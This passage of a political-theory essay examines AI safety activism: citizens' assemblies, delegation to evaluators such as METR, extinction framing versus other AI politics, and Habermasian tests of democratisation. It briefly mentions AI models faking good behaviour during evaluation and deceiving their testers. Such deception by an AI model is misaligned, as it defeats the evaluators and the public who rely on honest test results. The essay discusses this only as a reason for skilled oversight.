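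A binding assembly on AI would also face an objection from Habermas's followers. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that letting a small random group decide for everyone means asking the rest of the population to defer blindly. However well the members deliberate, other citizens can't vote them out, and have no more control over the decision than if a panel of scientists had made it. Lafont would rather use such groups to provoke a wider debate, for instance by publicising how people's views change once they hear the evidence. On this view, Pull the Plug's assemblies would serve democracy better as advisers, provided that parliament had to respond to them.

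An assembly would also have to rely on witnesses, and the companies hold most of the facts about frontier models. Without a group like METR that has inside access, the assembly's members would hear only from the companies and from critics who have never seen the systems.

### Swapping one set of experts for another

A critic can point out that nearly all these proposals rely on specialists. METR's six researchers, CAISI's staff and California's would-be certifiers would replace the judgement of company experts with that of other experts, many from the same field. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, record the charge that researchers worried about out-of-control AI are a cloistered group, mostly highly educated white men, and so ill-equipped to represent the wider society. They regard the division into two hostile camps as a caricature, and find that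 both sides accept the need for strong regulation and for input from many disciplines. But even if the two sides agree on this much, these researchers could still be too narrow a group to represent society.

The reply is that every democracy delegates inspection. Nobody votes on whether an aircraft's bolts are tight enough or a drug trial was large enough, and passengers and patients are better off for it. Specialists do the measuring, and the public controls them through ministers who appoint the inspectors, legislators who write the standard, and courts and parliamentary committees that can examine the inspectors' reasons. No assembly could learn in three weekends how to tell whether a model is faking good behaviour during a test, and Anthropic is right to insist that evaluators have this skill.

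Delegation is safe only while those controls work, and they can fail even in well-run industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and after two crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened the rules in 2020. But Congress could do that because the power was its own: it had set the legal standard for a safe aircraft and could hold the regulator and the company to account for missing it.

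AI evaluators have no comparable standard to apply. American federal law does not set how much risk of catastrophe a developer may take, and SB 53 requires companies to publish and follow their own frameworks. So when METR assesses whether a risk is acceptable, it has to rely on the company's promises or its own judgement. Measuring how often a model deceives its testers is a job for specialists, but how much of that risk the public should bear, and for what benefits, is a practical question that a legislature has to answer before the comparison with aircraft inspectors holds. Amodei's proposed law could set such a standard, as could a parliament advised by one of Pull the Plug's assemblies. The White House accord does not set one, and its outside auditors will report to the boards of the companies that hired them.

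## Does the warning of extinction crowd out other political questions about AI?

A law could limit how much risk of catastrophe a company may take and still leave most questions about AI open, including who should own the most capable models, what a society owes to people whose work they take over, and what people want such machines for. Critics can accept the advocates' whole record, including bills and marches, and still object that a warning of extinction pushes these questions aside, because if everyone may die, survival comes first and the rest can wait. On this view, a movement could hold mass protests and still depoliticise AI.

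### The argument from climate politics

When Erik Swyngedouw, a geographer at the University of Manchester, wrote *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010), climate change was high on the policy agenda and seemed more political than ever. Yet influential philosophers were saying that democracies were losing the capacity for real political disagreement. Swyngedouw argued that both observations were correct, because people talked about the climate in a way that left them little to disagree about.

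The philosophers called this condition *post-political*. For Chantal Mouffe, politics exists because people want incompatible things, and democracy lets them fight as opponents who accept each other's right to take part. Jacques Rancière reserves the word "politics" for moments when people whom the existing order does not count insist on being counted as equals. In a post-political society, parties still compete, officials consult and protesters march, but they argue only about how to manage an order whose basic features, including the market economy, nobody seriously proposes to change.

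Suppose a river threatens a town. Everyone wants a flood barrier, and the council holds crowded, lively meetings about its height. People speak sincerely, but nobody asks why the cheap housing is on the flood plain or who allowed builders to put it there, which are questions that would divide them.

This resembles depoliticisation as Habermas described it, but the remedies differ. Habermas wanted citizens to argue until they could agree on reasons. Mouffe has criticised this because she thinks every consensus excludes somebody and hides the exclusion. A follower of Habermas could accept a movement with one overriding aim if people had reached that aim through open argument, whereas Swyngedouw would distrust the movement because everybody agreed.

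He found the same pattern in most talk of climate catastrophe. The threat is to humanity as a whole, so its victims are "people" in general, without classes or opposing interests. The Occupied Times' *Fetishisms of Apocalypse* puts it more bluntly, saying that once catastrophe is universal, the difference between hotel cleaners and hedge fund managers stops mattering. In such talk, the blame falls on carbon dioxide rather than on the people who profit from emitting it. Campaigners call on those already in charge to act, and the response is targets, new technology and carbon markets run by specialists, without anyone having to describe the society they would prefer.

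Swyngedouw doesn't dispute the science. *The Climate Deadlock and the Unbearable Lightness of Climate Populism* (ECPS, 2025), an account of his lecture to a summer school on populism, reports his view that the environmental apocalypse has already reached some people, very unevenly, and that treating it as a future event everyone will share hides this.

Events since 2010 count partly against him. In 2018 the French government planned to raise fuel taxes, partly to cut emissions, and people who depended on their cars blocked roundabouts across the country until the government gave way. One of their slogans linked the end of the world to the end of the month, when the money runs out. A threat to everyone had not kept the question of who pays out of politics for good, but it took a revolt to bring that question back.

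### The version aimed at AI

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions, makes a similar case about AI. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to the reasoning about those risks from effective altruists and from *longtermists*, who think effects on the far future should dominate decisions now.

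They first accuse such people of determinism. They argue that once superintelligence is treated as inevitable, nobody asks which kinds of AI we want, who should develop them and under what constraints, and the debate shrinks to how to align it. The charge fits some of their examples well. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two writers close to effective altruism, who called it a "tempting plan" to align superintelligent AI and then rely on it to solve our other problems, and who thought this made sense in many cases. That plan would postpone political decisions until AI could make them. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also list problems that cannot wait, including AI-enabled autocracy.

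As an example of pessimistic determinism, Loi and colleagues cite an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned of extinction for longer than almost anyone. This example works less well than their others, because the article demands that governments shut down AI development and so treats superintelligence as something people can refuse to build.

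Loi and colleagues also object to longtermists' arithmetic. Longtermists multiply a small probability of extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and the result outweighs any present concern, including human rights. The probabilities come from expert opinion, not from counting events, so their precision is false. This is a good objection to longtermism, but the warning of extinction doesn't depend on longtermism. A 1 per cent chance of killing everybody now alive already amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, and many campaigners think the chance is much higher. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", defends the ordinary rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Following this rule doesn't commit anyone to neglecting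 everything else, just as people who insure their houses against fire still mend the roof.

The charge closest to Swyngedouw's is that preventing extinction only looks like a neutral aim. Hardly anybody favours extinction, so a campaign against it seems to stand above politics, and officials who take it up avoid confrontations over rights and trade-offs. Loi and colleagues add that this suits the companies, because the risk of extinction doesn't threaten their present business. That is true if a company only has to pay for alignment research, but not if it has to stop training models.

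In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix take the argument further. They compare fear of AI to a moral panic, in which a society blames a scapegoat for troubles that have deeper causes. They point out that "AI" covers many unrelated technologies, so people who fear "it" imagine a single agent with a will of its own and lose sight of those who build and profit from AI. While people discuss whether such an agent could escape control, questions about who owns the data, uses the water and keeps the gains go unanswered. Decisions about energy, infrastructure and working conditions then look purely technical, and Luccioni and LaCroix say explicitly that this depoliticises them.

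### Checking the parallel against the safety texts

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a text by MIRI, which warns of extinction, with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute that Timnit Gebru founded. They asked what future each text describes, who would win and lose in it, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

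MIRI's text matches much of Swyngedouw's description. MIRI warns that all of humanity loses if a superintelligence has the wrong goals, and that a better future can follow only once people have secured safety and survival. Its remedy is a global "off switch" that governments would control jointly. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that such a remedy implicitly favours technocratic and centralised government. However, they examined only one text for each camp, and MIRI is gloomier than most safety organisations.

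The one-sentence statement of May 2023 fits the charge of depoliticisation even better. It lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which nobody supports, whereas some people gain from unemployment or monopoly. The pause letter, published two months earlier, had included questions about jobs and propaganda, so the campaign's agenda narrowed as its signatories became more prominent.

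Specialists as a whole have more varied concerns. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power, picked by 23.5 per cent. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk. Many of them do not campaign for AI safety, but the result makes it hard to argue that the people who define AI's dangers recognise only one aim.

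The parallel with climate change breaks down over who is to blame. Carbon dioxide comes from billions of engines and boilers, including the protesters' own, whereas frontier models come from a few companies, and campaigners march to their offices. Even MIRI complains in its text that the laboratories are not treating the problem seriously and are deliberately building systems that pursue goals.

Swyngedouw has since said, in his 2025 lecture, that radical climate movements also draw simple oppositions and distract attention from capitalism. He develops the point in *Illiberal Climate Populism*, from the Illiberalism Studies Program, which describes populism as a belief in an undivided People whom "the Elites" have betrayed. A crowd outside OpenAI that speaks for humanity against a few reckless executives fits this description, because the crowd is still undivided.

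But the answer makes his theory hard to satisfy. Under it, campaigners are post-political if they name no opponent and populists if they name one, so it seems that only a movement against capitalism could pass. Someone who doesn't share that aim can still take from him the narrower point that it matters what campaigners want from the opponent they name. Campaigners who ask Anthropic only to be careful accept that a private company should be making such machines, while asking what entitles it to make them raises a question about ownership.

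"Solutions left to managers" describes only some of AI safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that current methods of risk assessment make AI technologists the decision-makers, because they close the channels through which the public's values could affect how much risk is acceptable. This is a strong objection to company safety frameworks but a weaker one to a ban on superintelligence. Swyngedouw sees carbon markets as change that leaves everything as it was because they let oil companies go on selling oil. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would forbid several of the world's richest companies from building the product they have promised their investors.

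### What extinction headlines do to other worries

Whether the warning displaces other concerns is partly a question of fact. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They assigned people to read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

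The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. If the "distraction hypothesis" is right, people who have just read about extinction will rate immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, as less important. The table gives the average change in ratings after participants read the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their statistics for the chance that some tests would succeed by luck.

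| What participants rated | Study 1: February 2024, 3,000 Americans | Study 2: May 2024, 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans | Study 3: June 2024, 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12, not significant |
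| Likelihood of immediate harm (scale of 1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (scale of 1 to 10) | – | −0.42, just short of significance | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and most of the results show no fall in other worries. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which fits the distraction hypothesis, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In Study 3, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

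Safety advocates have emphasised this evidence. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi more cautiously report finding no consistent evidence for it, and Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

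Their caution is right, because the experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. Someone who has heard about extinction every week for three years may react differently. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a newspaper has to choose what to put on its front page. Finally, the study measured concern about immediate harms, and people can worry a great deal about job losses without ever asking who should own the machines that cause them. All the figures in the table are therefore compatible with Swyngedouw's argument.

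Later research suggests that the warning may be too weak to crowd out much in the public mind. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential growth hard to grasp and don't see how the story relates to their own lives. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, so they had no reason to play down a message that worked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, before and after they heard the case. It asked how likely they thought extinction was, how confident they were and how high a priority it should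 be, but not about anything the warning might displace.

### Seats, money and hearings

The extinction warning may affect politicians differently from the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a writer who wants more work on catastrophic risk, says that extinction is the wrong way to rouse the public. But it credits ControlAI's team of three with using the warning to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. If the warning moves legislators more than voters, crowding out is most likely where time and seats are limited, and a survey of voters would miss it. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, takes the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas,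 funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the critics' clearest example, because its focus on catastrophe determined who was invited. The British government brought together about a hundred people for two days to discuss the dangers of frontier models. In an open letter, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, defend the summit's focus. They say that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits address warming rather than local air pollution. But a few American companies sell AI to employers everywhere, so its effect on work is hardly local.

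The evidence from legislation suggests that warnings of extinction have not crowded out other questions about AI. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, challenge the distraction argument claim by claim, asking whether each supposed effect exists and whether warnings of extinction caused it. They cite the other AI bills that Newsom signed in the month of his veto, and President Biden's executive order, which dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risk. Oldenburg and Papyshev interpret the same order as a scheme for technical containment that sidelined labour. Their interpretation fits the order's computing threshold but overlooks its sections on workers.

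Luccioni and LaCroix provide more recent evidence against their own thesis. They report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026 midterm elections, and that San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily halted construction. These disputes grew in the year when talk of extinction, which supposedly displaces them, was most prominent. They might have grown faster without it, but there is no way to test this.

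The effect on funding is harder to judge. Loi and colleagues point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. Swoboda and colleagues answer that organisations working on AI ethics have kept their funding and that public interest in their subject has held steady or grown. Neither fact shows what donors would have done otherwise. Open Philanthropy's other large causes include malaria and farm animals, so if AI safety has drawn money away from anything, it may well have been from those causes rather than from research on algorithms and labour. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction, and a laboratory has a limited number of engineers.

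### A pause as an answer to "who may build what?"

Advocates can also argue that the question of survival is connected to the question of ownership. A company that has bought the chips, hired the engineers and gathered the data would normally be free to train whatever it likes. A pause would take away that freedom, which is a fairly drastic limit on what owners may do with their property.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic of the danger, unintentionally helped this argument when he wrote that the simple way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reply that the pause letter can be read as an attempt to put this principle into practice. DAIR takes a similar position for quite different reasons. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that, of their three cases, only DAIR puts refusal at the centre, meaning that not building a technology can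 be a principled choice. But MIRI also wants people to refuse to build a machine, and a more powerful one.

The reasons for refusing an AI system still matter because they determine when the refusal ends. DAIR would refuse a system that the people affected do not want, however well it works. Someone who refuses superintelligence only because it might kill everyone would have no objection once engineers had made it safe, even if one company owned it. The demand for "strong public buy-in" in the 2025 statement on superintelligence was an attempt to add a condition besides safety.

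A pause would also affect who owns the most capable models. If governments stopped all training beyond the present frontier, the companies that lead today would go on selling those models, and nobody could overtake them while the pause lasted. Luccioni and LaCroix warn that licences and computing thresholds may favour large laboratories in the same way. Advocates could combine a pause with a tax on the leaders' profits or a public stake in their models. Stop the AI Race has asked only for a halt, whereas Irreplaceable asked for both a halt and a share of the gains in its October walkout.

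## Does rallying the public around a risk that experts defined count as democratisation?

Campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" have not explained how anyone would recognise it. Habermas's *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) takes up a general form of this problem, asking how millions of people who will never meet could still make the laws they obey. In the 1960s he had wanted experts, politicians and citizens to question one another, but had said little about where they would do it. The later book describes the institutions, and includes a short passage on nuclear weapons and genetic engineering that safety advocates could quote in their defence.

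### How an argument becomes a law

The book rests on the *discourse principle*, which holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion, meaning one in which nobody threatens, bribes or manipulates anyone and people change their minds only because of reasons. Habermas first used the principle to explain morality. In *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy*, Flynn describes how he adapted it to politics as the *democracy principle*, which holds that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it in a law-making process that proceeds by argument and is itself established by law.

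Both principles depend on what people *could* accept, so a parliament need not wait until everyone agrees. The democracy principle also allows several kinds of reason: pragmatic reasons about the best means to a goal, ethical reasons about how a community wants to live, and moral reasons about what is fair to everybody. Where interests remain opposed, the parties may bargain, as long as the bargaining is fair. Bohman, in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State* (1994), cites American health care as a debate in which people use all of these at once.

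SB 1047 is another example. It raises the pragmatic question of whether using 10^26 operations in training is a good sign that a model is dangerous, the ethical question of whether Californians want to live in a place where companies build first and answer questions later, and the moral question of whether a company may expose strangers to a danger they never accepted.

The moral question seems to favour the safety campaigners, since almost everyone could agree to a rule that nobody may gamble with all our lives without asking. But no technology is free of risk, so legislators would have to say how large a chance counts as a gamble. The warning of extinction doesn't settle that, because people have different reasons for accepting or refusing a risk. Someone with a fatal illness who hopes that AI will find a cure may accept odds that a healthy person would refuse.

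Habermas thinks such arguments have to run on two tracks. The first is the informal public of conversations, clubs, campaigns and newspapers. He counts it as an advantage that this public decides nothing, because people without a deadline for voting can take up unfamiliar problems and spend longer on them. He compares this public to a warning system with sensors throughout society. The second track is parliaments and courts, which can make binding decisions and so have to test reasons more strictly, but are poor at noticing trouble by themselves. A parliament that listens only to lobbyists and its own staff could follow every procedure and still fail his test.

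Law connects both tracks to government offices and companies. Officials follow rules and budgets, and companies follow prices, so neither will act on an argument merely because it is good. Citizens can argue about a law in ordinary language, while officials and companies have to take its penalties into account. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million, for example, turn the opinion that developers shouldn't hide dangers into a financial risk for companies. In Habermas's terms, law converts communicative power, which comes from agreement reached through free argument, into *administrative power*, the state's ability to give orders and enforce them.

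Flynn finds Habermas unclear about where communicative power begins. On a wide reading, two citizens who convince each other of something political have produced a little of it. On a narrow reading, it arises only when an elected body takes up the public's reasons and makes a decision, and until then campaigners have only *influence*. Habermas borrowed that term from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. People with influence can get others to accept beliefs that nobody is currently testing.

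Most of what the public believes about extinction from AI rests on influence in this sense. When Geoffrey Hinton warns of it, few listeners can check his reasoning, so they trust him because of his career. Habermas does not object to this, because nobody has time to check everything. But he insists that "not influence per se, but influence transformed into communicative power" makes political decisions legitimate.

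### Three routes to the agenda

To explain how an issue gets from one track to the other, Habermas used a scheme from political science. Cobb, Ross and Ross (1976), in *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process*, distinguished the *public agenda*, the issues that have the public's attention, from the *formal agenda*, the issues that decision-makers have taken up. They described three ways on to the formal agenda:

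- **Inside access.** Officials, or groups close to them, raise an issue and settle it among themselves without trying to involve the wider public.
- **Mobilisation.** Political leaders have already put an issue on the formal agenda, and then turn to the public because they need its support.
- **Outside initiative.** A group with little access to decision-makers states a grievance and wins over other groups until the issue is on the public agenda. Public pressure then forces it on to the formal one.

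AI safety advocates have used all three. The experts who briefed Rishi Sunak before the Bletchley summit had inside access. Most of SB 1047's history fits mobilisation, because the bill was already before the legislature when its supporters set out to win over the wider public. It looks like a bill that came from outside because campaign groups sponsored it. PauseAI is trying the outside route and is still looking for other groups to win over.

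Habermas thought that issues normally take one of the first two routes, because governments have most of the power to raise a subject and the mass media prefer material from powerful, well-organised suppliers. When people sense a crisis, the outside route opens up and groups on the margins can have a surprisingly large effect. His examples include the nuclear arms race, nuclear energy, genetic engineering, poverty in the Third World, feminism, immigration, and ecological threats such as acid rain and the extinction of species.

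He notes that hardly any of these issues came from governments or large organisations. The people who first raised them were "intellectuals, concerned citizens, radical professionals, self-proclaimed 'advocates,' and the like". The issues then moved into newspapers, universities and professional associations, and later into citizens' initiatives and social movements, which dramatised them until the mass media took notice. Sometimes the issues reached party programmes, courts and parliaments only after mass protests or sensational actions.

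This passage is the best support for safety advocates in Habermas, because experts defined several of the dangers on his list. Nobody could have seen the chemistry of acid rain with the naked eye. Habermas had seen such a case himself in April 1957, when the West German government wanted nuclear weapons for its army and eighteen leading nuclear scientists published a protest from Göttingen. They warned that hydrogen bombs could probably already wipe out the country's population, and they refused to help make or test nuclear weapons. They added that they did not feel competent to propose policies for the great powers.

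The Göttingen scientists stated the physical danger as experts and left most of the politics to others. The Social Democrats and trade unions took up the cause in 1958 with a campaign called "Fight Atomic Death", which Habermas, then a young researcher in Frankfurt, joined. The Bundestag still voted to equip the army with nuclear-capable weapons, although the warheads stayed under American control. When Social Democrats in several regions tried to hold referendums on nuclear weapons, the constitutional court stopped them because defence was a federal responsibility.

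### How well AI fits the passage

Early warnings about AI also came from people about as marginal as anyone on Habermas's list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university degree, wrote about AI risk online for years before many academics took him seriously, and Nick Bostrom was a philosopher rather than an engineer.

The fit with Habermas's passage is much worse after that, because the passage assumes that large organisations resist an issue until outsiders force it on them. The warning reached rich donors, AI companies and ministers before it reached most of the public, so inside access helped move the issue from the margins to the centre. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. The nuclear industry's executives had not warned the public about meltdowns in that way.

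The movement's structure raises a similar doubt. *Four models of the public sphere in modern democracies* (Ferree, Gamson and colleagues, 2002) explains that Habermas divides groups outside government into two kinds. *Autonomous* groups are small, informal and close to their members' everyday lives, and he expects them to argue more freely because they have no organisation to protect. *Power-regulated* groups have staff, hierarchies and budgets. A local PauseAI group is autonomous, but the Center for AI Safety is clearly power-regulated.

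Ferree and colleagues add that critics doubt whether grassroots groups argue better, and they treat this as a question for research. The AI record supports some doubt. Daniel Colson and Dean Ball, two think-tank professionals who disagreed about SB 1047, wrote the fairest public summary of the case for and against it for their joint poll. Habermas's distinction is more useful for seeing who can set a group's aims. Members of a small group can set them at the next meeting, whereas a foundation's grantees have to take the foundation into account.

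Since 1992 it has become easier to reach the public directly. Jacob Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic reached millions of people without any editor choosing to publish it. Habermas (2022) was wary of this development. He thought that digital platforms make every reader a potential author but drop the checking and selecting that editors used to do, so the public breaks up into circles that confirm what their members already think. Coxon's post plainly spread beyond its own circle, but a count of views can't show how many people weighed what he wrote.

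### Four tests

Habermas never offered a checklist, but his account yields four questions to ask about a campaign:

1. **Who raised the issue?** In the outside route, people without power start the process. It counts against a campaign if officials or large organisations started it, but not if the people on the margins happened to be experts.
2. **Can the public change the definition of the risk and the aims, or only ratify them?** By the discourse principle, those affected have to be able to refuse a proposal and put forward another. People who can only approve a text are not its authors.
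3. **Did support form through argument, or did campaigners collect it as acclamation?** Influence gets people to agree with beliefs they haven't tested. Their agreement becomes a reason for a law only if they could have heard the objections and changed their minds.
4. **Did it reach binding law?** If not, the campaign may have repoliticised a question, but it has not democratised it.

The second test covers more than the final vote. Carpenter argues in *Agenda Democracy* (2023) that an agenda is broader than the final choices put to decision-makers, and that many democracies have institutions that systematically make their agendas undemocratic. A possible example is California's "suspense file", from which a committee advanced SB 1047 with major amendments.

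The table applies the tests to the advocates' four main kinds of campaign.

| Test | SB 1047 | Polls | Pause protests | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised it? | Three campaign groups and a state senator, with experts describing the danger | Campaigners and a business lobby, which paid for the questions | Citizens who took up a specialists' warning, joined in 2026 by unions, teachers and climate groups | A non-profit and well-known scientists, followed by two members of Congress |
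| Could the public change the risk or the aims? | In part: organised groups changed the duties, but the bill stayed confined to catastrophes | No: respondents chose among fixed answers | Yes at the October walkout, hardly at the marches for a treaty | In principle, since the public could refuse even a safe machine, but nobody has said how |
| Argument or acclamation? | Argument in the legislature, mostly acclamation outside it | Acclamation, apart from the dispute over the wording | Some argument, chiefly among people already worried about AI | Acclamation so far, from signatures and 2,000 survey answers |
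| Binding law? | Both houses passed it and the governor vetoed it; the weaker SB 53 became law | No | No | No, only a bill introduced in September 2026 |

SB 1047 does best, because its supporters had to answer opponents and change the text when they couldn't. The changes mostly concerned means, such as who would audit a developer and when it had to be able to shut a model down. Economic Security California Action wanted to widen the aims with a rule about the prices of computing power, but the rule was removed. Legislators could have kept it, so experts alone did not set the bill's scope. But a Californian more worried about her job than about biological weapons had little chance of getting her concern into a bill on this subject.

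The protests partly meet the second test, because newcomers set their own demands at the October walkout but did not redefine the risk the specialists had in mind.

The superintelligence statement would give the public a right to refuse, but campaigners collected support for it in the way Habermas trusted least. Signing takes more initiative than answering a pollster, but signatories could not amend the demand and did not have to defend it to anyone who disagreed. A similar law would do much better on the third test if candidates had to argue over it in an election campaign.

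Local opposition to data centres passes all four tests more easily than any of the other cases, partly because residents did not need experts to tell them that their electricity bills had gone up. But a planning committee cannot ban the training of a model.

None of this means that specialists hinder democratisation by identifying the risk. By Habermas's standard, the more serious failing is that campaigners have usually also asked the public to endorse the specialists' conclusion about what to do.

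### Breaking the law to reopen an argument

Habermas accepted that a group without money or access may have to do more than argue. But he wanted protest to serve the argument, which made him a difficult ally. In 1968, after quarrelling with the student movement over direct action, he urged its members to use the freedoms that liberal institutions gave them for a "radical reformism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

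By 1983 Habermas was defending protesters who broke the law by sitting down in front of military bases in West Germany, where NATO was about to station new American nuclear missiles. Conservatives wanted the state to treat them as ordinary offenders. Habermas called civil disobedience a test of a mature constitutional state, which recognises that a legal decision can still be wrong.

In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas describes civil disobedience as the last means of getting opposing arguments heard. The acts must be public, non-violent and symbolic, and the protesters must believe that a lawful decision violates the constitution's principles. They ask officials to reopen a closed matter and appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Force would defeat the purpose, because it can make people give way out of fear without changing their minds.

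Part of his reasoning applies strongly to AI. He thinks a minority can accept losing a vote because it may later persuade the majority and reverse the decision. An irreversible decision removes that chance, as opponents of the missiles pointed out. If the campaigners are right about superintelligence, a mistake would leave nobody to form a later majority. Supporters of rapid development can reply that delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies waiting for a cure that AI might have found. Still, a society can end a pause whenever it likes.

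Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's entrance meet several of the conditions. The members acted openly and without violence, accepted arrest, and wanted to explain themselves to a jury. The blockades do not fit the rest of the description because there was no official decision to reopen. No legislature had ever debated and approved building superintelligence. A company had decided to attempt it, and the law did not forbid this. Campaigners could say this gives them a stronger case than the missile protesters had, since those protesters had at least lost a debate in parliament. If so, they should demand a public decision, but Stop AI was trying to make a company stop.

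The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke no law. Guido Reichstadter and Michaël Trazzi gave public reasons, and their suffering got those reasons into the press. It also put pressure on the executives, who might have given in to save a man's life without being persuaded. Habermas's account does not clearly cover this kind of pressure, though it would probably count in the strikers' favour that they could hurt only themselves.

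### Fraser: who is missing, and who decides

Critics of Habermas's standard could say that a campaign might pass all four tests and still leave out much of the population. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser made the best-known version of this criticism in "Rethinking the Public Sphere" (1990). Habermas had praised the eighteenth-century coffee houses because people there set rank aside and argued as if they were equals. Fraser replied that acting as if people are equal mostly helps those who already speak in the approved way. Women and workers were largely absent from these discussions, so the men present could mistake their own concerns for everybody's.

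She argued that excluded groups need discussions of their own, which she called *subaltern counterpublics*. In the United States, feminists built one out of journals, bookshops, conferences and meetings. There they coined terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" for experiences that women had until then mostly had to treat as private misfortunes. These wrongs came to public attention because the women who suffered them worked out how to describe them. Habermas largely accepted the criticism, and *Between Facts and Norms* allows for many overlapping publics, with boundaries open enough for arguments to pass between them.

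Fraser's example suggests that people can define a danger from their own experience, an approach AI safety has seldom used. The illustrators who marched in London and the gig workers whom Timnit Gebru and her colleagues wanted to hear from can say from experience what AI does to them. Nobody has experienced extinction, so a movement that starts from it will tend to be led by the arguments of people who can reason about it in the abstract, most of whom are highly educated. Early AI safety did resemble a counterpublic in some ways, since it had its own forums and vocabulary and put up with years of ridicule. But it was never subaltern, because many of its members had well-paid jobs and some had billionaire patrons.

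Her second objection concerns power. Fraser calls a public *weak* if it only forms opinions and *strong* if it also makes decisions, as a parliament does. Habermas adopted the distinction but valued the weak public's freedom from the pressure to decide. Fraser was more worried that those in power can ignore it, and she wanted to consider arrangements in which the same people discuss and decide, such as workplaces run by their staff. By Fraser's definition, nearly every AI campaign has addressed or created a weak public. Pull the Plug's binding citizens' assemblies would be strong publics, but only the people chosen by lot would get to decide.

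Employees of AI companies are well placed to challenge their employers, because they know more than any outsider and can withhold their labour. But if they gained the power to halt a model, the public would have no more control over them than over their bosses. Fraser raised this problem when she asked how strong publics of this kind would be accountable to the weaker ones outside them.

She later added that the people a decision affects often live in a different country from those who make it. Habermas's discourse principle covers everyone affected and his democracy principle only citizens, so the gap between them is wide here. He thought a single issue could temporarily create a public across borders, as the wars in Vietnam and Iraq did. The November marches for a treaty, which organisers planned for about 20 cities, were a small attempt at that. Even a treaty would give Nigerians a voice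 only through their government, and only if that government took part.

### Mouffe: can the opponents remain opponents?

Chantal Mouffe's complaint that every consensus excludes somebody also applies to the four tests. In "Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?" (1999), she argues that better procedures cannot prevent this exclusion, because people can only argue within some shared understanding of what counts as a reason. She therefore sees any consensus as a temporary victory by one side. She wants democracy to turn *antagonism*, a struggle between enemies, into *agonism*, a struggle between adversaries, and to give people's passions an outlet instead of asking citizens to set them aside.

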